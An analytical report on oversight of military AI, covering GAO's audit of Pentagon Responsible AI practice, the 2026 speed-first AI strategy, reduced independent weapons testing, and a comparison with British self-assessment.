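Reporting incidents is more practical, because the other side often sees part of the event. Marijan gives the example of an autonomous drone that leaves its permitted zone because of a classification error. The neighbouring state may take the incursion for the start of an attack. A prompt message could explain the error, and the neighbour could compare that explanation with its own radar track. The United States and China had already agreed on a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue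 amid AI tensions*. A state could abuse such a channel by blaming software for a deliberate probe, so its explanation will be more credible if the drone turns back at once and the same "error" does not keep happening.

Marijan would go further and set up an international registry where states voluntarily report their doctrines, types of system, safety measures, incidents and near misses. She expects that as more countries take part, others will feel pressure to join. States were reluctant to sign even general principles in Spain, which is a reason to doubt that this would happen quickly.

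### Does openness build trust?

Governments often assume that transparency builds trust. When Britain released a batch of transparency records in December 2024, a minister described transparency as crucial to public trust in algorithmic tools, according to a UK government press release. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), a post on the official Data in government blog, called the scheme internationally renowned as best practice. The government had not yet assessed whether the records achieve their aims.

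Publishing information about a system can lower trust in it, and sometimes it should. The figures for Maven in bad weather gave readers good reason to trust it less in those conditions. Releasing them served the public even if it made the system less popular. A ministry that judges its openness by whether approval rises has an incentive to publish only good news.

Publishing information can also reassure people without telling them much, as in the research on apparent transparency that Razin and Alexander cite. The Textio record has dozens of completed fields but no performance results, and its length may lead readers to assume that somebody outside the company has checked the program.

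Publishing less can also reduce trust. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, noticed that the veterans department had published less detail about its safeguards in 2025 than in 2024. She told FedScoop that the department might still be taking the same care, but that the missing detail gave her "a lot less confidence" that it was. This is one expert's reaction, but a reasonable one, because outsiders cannot tell whether a department still applies a safeguard it no longer mentions.

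Surveys are better evidence of what the public already thinks than of how disclosure changes those views. Marijan cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries, in which 54 per cent were wary of trusting AI and about 70 per cent thought regulation was needed. The survey covered AI in general, and someone who distrusts a chatbot's medical advice may feel differently about a missile interceptor. Ipsos found in *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) that 61 per cent of people across 28 countries opposed using fully autonomous weapons.

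In survey experiments for *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Horowitz found that Americans became more supportive of autonomous weapons when other countries were developing them, and more willing to use them when they would protect US forces. Neither circumstance shows whether a weapon works, so a government could raise support by stressing the threat without releasing any test results.

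Neither Ipsos nor Horowitz tested whether publishing evidence helps people judge a military system. An experiment could test this by describing two border tools, one that passed its tests and one that failed in snow, and showing the test summaries to half of the participants. The summaries would have helped people tell the tools apart if they raised trust in the one that passed and lowered it in the one that failed. An equal rise in trust for both tools would suggest that publication had reassured people without informing them.

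## Do defence organisations follow their own rules?

Outsiders can read many of the rules for military AI, but they can rarely see whether anyone follows them. The fullest public check is the US Government Accountability Office's audit of the Department of Defense, published on 14 October 2026. The audit took two years, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

The audit covers "Responsible AI", the department's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. A May 2021 memorandum set out six tenets, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 lines of effort. The department's AI office, the CDAO, writes the guidance. The armed services and agencies, which the department calls components, must carry it out and find the staff to do so.

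### What ten projects told the auditors

GAO surveyed ten components between 12 June and 14 August 2025 and asked each about one AI use case. The ten were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, three defence agencies, and the commands for special operations and cyber warfare. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives these results:

| Finding | Out of ten |
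|---|---|
| The component had taken at least one step to apply the tenet on governance | 10 |
| Its guidance set up an oversight body, or began to | 9 |
| Its guidance took steps towards oversight activities | 7 |
| The respondent expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment | 7 |
| The respondent did not know whether there would be such monitoring | 3 |
| The office had identified operational risks | 6 |
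| The office had not identified any | 4 |
| No requirement for the project matched the tenets | 4 |

The favourable results on oversight bodies and activities reflect what components had written into their guidance. Guidance is a necessary start, but a board it describes may never have examined a system.

Almost any AI tool can fail somewhere, as the vehicle-flagging tool does when vehicles are under nets, so an empty list of risks usually means that nobody has finished looking for them. This may be because some of the projects were in early stages, as Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, said in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). A team years from fielding its tool also has a reasonable excuse for having no monitoring plan. The four projects whose requirements left out the tenets are harder to excuse, because requirements come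 first and testers later work from them.

The three kinds of unfavourable answer add up to 11 across ten projects, so at least one project gave more than one. All 11 could come from as few as four projects, or they could be spread across all ten. If only four projects had problems, those teams would need attention, whereas problems in all ten would suggest a fault in the guidance or the support.

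GAO warns that the results cannot be generalised to the whole department. The ten use cases are less than 3 per cent of the 378 the department had counted, and CDAO officials thought the real total was probably higher. Even if GAO had drawn the ten at random, a result of four in ten would be consistent with a department-wide share of anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. GAO also took one case from each component, which gives a small agency the same weight as the Army.

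A team that ignores the tenets may not be breaking a binding rule. Czyz told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction, although people who build AI tools at the Pentagon consider them important. The department's manual on operational testing of AI is binding on programmes, but the answers about the tenets do not show how well they follow the manual.

### Why the guidance was slow to reach projects

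The survey took place near the end of a gap in meetings of the Responsible AI Working Council, the permanent group through which staff across the department are supposed to solve shared problems. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which CDAO officials blamed on other work, including a toolkit for generative AI.

Officials from four components told GAO that collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during the gap. For example, Bot Mutiny reports that Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating work under the 2022 plan, and that Air Force officials struggled to obtain other components' practices while building their own oversight structure. The council now meets again, but it has no charter that sets its duties or how often it meets, and GAO warns that it could lapse again.

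The CDAO division that supports this work is also understaffed. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts, including an AI ethicist, but in February 2026 only three were filled. CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. The three people in post do not have to review all 378 use cases, because components do most of the work, but project staff told GAO that better access to expertise would help them apply the guidance.

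Oliverio reports that the department had not finished 29 of the 64 lines of effort by April 2026. It had completed the other 35 in roughly four years, and at that pace the rest would take about three more. This count gives every task equal weight, but one of the first that components completed was to designate or hire a lead for responsible AI, which is probably easier than building a way to monitor a deployed model.

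Some teams could understand the guidance and be willing to follow it, but still be unable to. A Marine Corps respondent said that the department's responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems. An Air Force respondent said that companies' proprietary models came with too little information about their data, algorithms or characteristics.

These weaknesses dated back to at least late 2024, when the DoD Inspector General evaluated the CDAO's work on AI strategy and policy and concluded that the CDAO needed to act to ensure effective governance.

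GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing needs. The department agreed by email but had done neither by 22 October, according to NPR, though that was only eight days after publication. Its record on earlier recommendations is more discouraging. Those on AI collaboration and the AI workforce were still open in May 2026, and GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry them out.

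### A strategy built around speed

The survey closed almost five months before Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued his AI strategy on 9 January 2026, so the answers describe earlier practice. In the strategy, the Department of War (2026) calls for an "AI-first" force and treats speed as the deciding factor in a military race.

It tells the CDAO to get the latest commercial models to users within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for choosing models. The seven priority projects had six months to produce a first demonstration with users, and their leaders report progress every month. The CDAO must measure how fast each project deploys and rank a wider group of AI projects by speed and impact.

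Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy does not define alignment, which in AI research usually means that a system does what its makers or users intend.

The strategy uses the phrase "test and evaluation" once, in a sentence about eliminating "blockers". This could mean that staff should remove whatever slows testing down, such as a shortage of test data. But the sentence ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that testing is itself one of the blockers. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth used a similar list in a speech that month and said that his department was "blowing up these barriers". A programme manager could cite this wording either to ask for another test range or to skip a test.

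The power to waive rules is clearer. The strategy creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board could not waive a test required by Congress, but it could presumably waive parts of the department's own manual on testing AI. It can also escalate other obstacles for immediate resolution. Officials must also speed up authorisations to operate, the approvals software needs before it can run on a military network, by having one office accept another's approval. This can save time without losing evidence, provided the second office uses the software in the same way as the first.

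The 30-day target will be easy to meet for some uses and very hard for others. To show that a new model fails in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, testers need 299 trials without a failure. For a pay chatbot, staff might check that many answers in a few days. If the model runs an agent that helps plan patrols, and each trial is a two-hour exercise, the tests would take about 20 hours a day for the whole month, and a single failure would make the target impossible to meet.

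Defence organisations have good reason to want new models quickly. Suppliers often fix faults in later versions, and the strategy describes frontier models as becoming "smarter and more robust every day". A slow approval process can leave soldiers with a model that is better documented but performs worse. But an average improvement can hide a new weakness. Version 5 of the vehicle-flagging tool, for example, was better at detecting armoured vehicles but missed half the trucks.

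Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use each system and how it affects missions. Usage figures measure reliance, so a tool that analysts accept without checking could score well. Measures of mission impact would be more useful if they counted errors as well as successes. The strategy leaves the choice of measures to the CDAO.

The strategy's passage on "Responsible AI" orders benchmarks for a model's "objectivity", but does not mention testing reliability or safety, or monitoring systems in use. It rejects "ideological 'tuning'" and suppliers' limits on lawful military use. The demand to remove such limits led to the dispute with Anthropic. The strategy does not repeal the six tenets, but it orders the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it. If the CDAO relaxes the guidance, more projects will comply even if none of them changes. Anyone who repeats the audit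 will therefore have to compare the rules as well as the answers.

### Where the AI office sits

On 14 August 2025, the day the survey closed, a memo made the CDAO report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary. Some analysts argued that the change could mean less attention to AI and "new bureaucratic barriers", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. By contrast, Andrew Mapes, the office's acting principal deputy, sees "a great opportunity for us to move much more quickly" in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).

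That disagreement is about how fast the department can field AI. For oversight, it matters more that the same under secretary also had to set up the Barrier Removal Board. GAO reports a similar combination of duties lower in the department. CDAO officials said the Responsible AI Division's task was to speed adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, and also to streamline policy and regulatory barriers.

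The two jobs are often compatible. For example, a shared test report can save four offices from each running the same trial. But when the jobs conflict, staff who want to keep a safeguard work for the official whose board can waive it. British military aviation keeps its regulator organisationally separate to avoid this conflict.

### Fewer independent testers

The department also has an independent office, DOT&E, that judges whether new weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its reorganisation after an internal review classed some of the office's functions as redundant or not required by law. The office then had 94 staff, 82 of them civilians, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*.

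The size of the cut is uncertain. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) puts it at nearly 100 civilian posts, more than the number of civilians in the earlier count. Vacant posts might explain the difference. By either count, the office was small enough for such a cut to change what it could do.

A separate audit, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*, found in June 2026 that the reductions limit how many programmes the office can oversee and how closely. The office's staff said the loss of expertise makes troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. A stoppage on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the loss of secure workspace made classified programmes harder to oversee.

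GAO relied on documents and interviews with officials, including some from the office itself. People who have just lost colleagues may overstate the damage, but they also know which programmes nobody now has time to examine. Nobody can settle the question by counting undocumented faults, because there is no record of them.

Oversight is thinnest for the equipment that the department fields fastest. In fiscal year 2024 the office received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of the "middle tier", a streamlined route for fielding new equipment. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the office's oversight list held 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier programmes in February 2026. The armed services' own test teams may still test the other 95 or so, but those teams belong to the services that want the equipment. The figures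 cover weapons of every kind, so they do not show how many AI-enabled systems have lost independent scrutiny.

Outsiders have also lost a source of evidence. In August 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the office had removed all its public reports from its website. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected in a letter that transparency about major weapons is among the office's most important functions (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

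### Does delay cost more than haste?

Supporters of the strategy can argue that a tool protects nobody until it is approved. Hegseth complained in January of staff and committee cycles that last months or years. A unit that waits two years for permission may also stop asking or use an unapproved tool.

Defenders of testing reply that failures also deter adoption. A pilot who distrusts an AI assistant can switch it off, and crews who trust a faulty system can kill their own side, as the Patriot crews did in 2003. GAO argues the department must develop AI responsibly so that troops can adopt it "quickly and confidently". Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Oliverio that responsible AI should mean the same as "operationally effective AI".

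The choice depends partly on how often an untested tool is worse than none. Suppose analysts miss 15 of every 100 vehicles without the vehicle-flagging tool. A sound version would cut that to 10, but a faulty one would raise it to 25, because analysts stop searching where the tool flags nothing. Six months of tests would show which version the army has, and 100 vehicles will cross the border in that time.

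Waiting means the army misses five more vehicles if the tool is sound, but ten fewer if it has a serious fault. Fielding the tool at once is therefore better, on average, only if the chance of a serious fault is below one in three.

That calculation assumes the army notices a fault within six months of fielding. If it takes 18 months, a faulty tool causes 30 extra misses, and the chance of a fault would have to be below one in seven to justify fielding quickly. Good monitoring therefore strengthens the case for speed. Three of GAO's ten respondents did not know whether monitoring would happen, which is a bad sign for a strategy of fielding quickly.

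The real numbers differ for every tool. The strategy estimates neither the harm from delay nor the share of new tools that fail, so its claim that slowness is the greater risk is a judgement without published evidence. The claim is most plausible for a ship with no other defence against a mass attack, and much less plausible for software that recommends targets when officers already have a working method they can keep using during the tests.

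The army's third choice is to field the tool in stages, as has been proposed for AI agents, with analysts still searching all the video themselves while they try it out. This takes more staff for a few months, but the analysts can catch what the software misses.

### Britain's account of itself

The British evidence is the Ministry of Defence's own October 2025 summary of statements from 17 defence organisations. Their senior officers for responsible AI reported progress in setting up governance, but said that organisations were short of qualified staff and had not yet put guidance into practice.

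Britain and the United States organise the work differently, but both found it easier to appoint responsible officers and write guidance than to find people who could apply that guidance to a particular system. The British shortfall is more excusable, because the directive JSP 936 was less than a year old when the ministry published its summary, whereas the American tenets were four years old when GAO ran its survey. But JSP 936 also imposes firmer duties than the American memo, so a British team that falls short is more clearly breaking a rule.

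Readers cannot compare the sizes of the gaps, because GAO's survey gives counts where the British summary has only "most" or "a minority". No summary of a second year's statements appears to have become public by early December 2026, so outsiders also cannot tell whether the staff shortage has eased.

An outside audit is usually more credible than a self-assessment. GAO's survey also depended on what officials said about their own projects, but GAO chose the questions, published the awkward answers and compared them with official records. The department's own documents, for example, showed which lines of effort were unfinished. The British officers' statements must also be based on evidence, but the public sees only the ministry's summary of them.

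In either kind of report, admissions deserve more weight than favourable answers. An official gains little by falsely claiming not to know about monitoring, whereas "yes, we will monitor it" is an easy promise to make. A reported staff shortage needs a little more caution, because it also supports a request for a bigger budget. GAO could compare the American shortage with the ten posts in the 2023 memo, but the British summary gives no such figure.

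Self-assessment can be broader and faster than an outside audit. The British exercise covers 17 organisations and should happen every year. GAO took two years to audit ten use cases, and the survey answers were 14 months old when it published them. By then the department had a new strategy and had moved its AI office.

A ministry could combine the two by requiring a self-assessment for every use case and having outside auditors check a random sample. For a list of 378, auditors could check about 77 to estimate the share that comply, to within ten percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. Examining 77 cases as thoroughly as GAO examined its ten would take too long. Auditors could instead ask each sampled project for its signed risk acceptance and latest monitoring report, and visit only those whose documents are missing or look doubtful.
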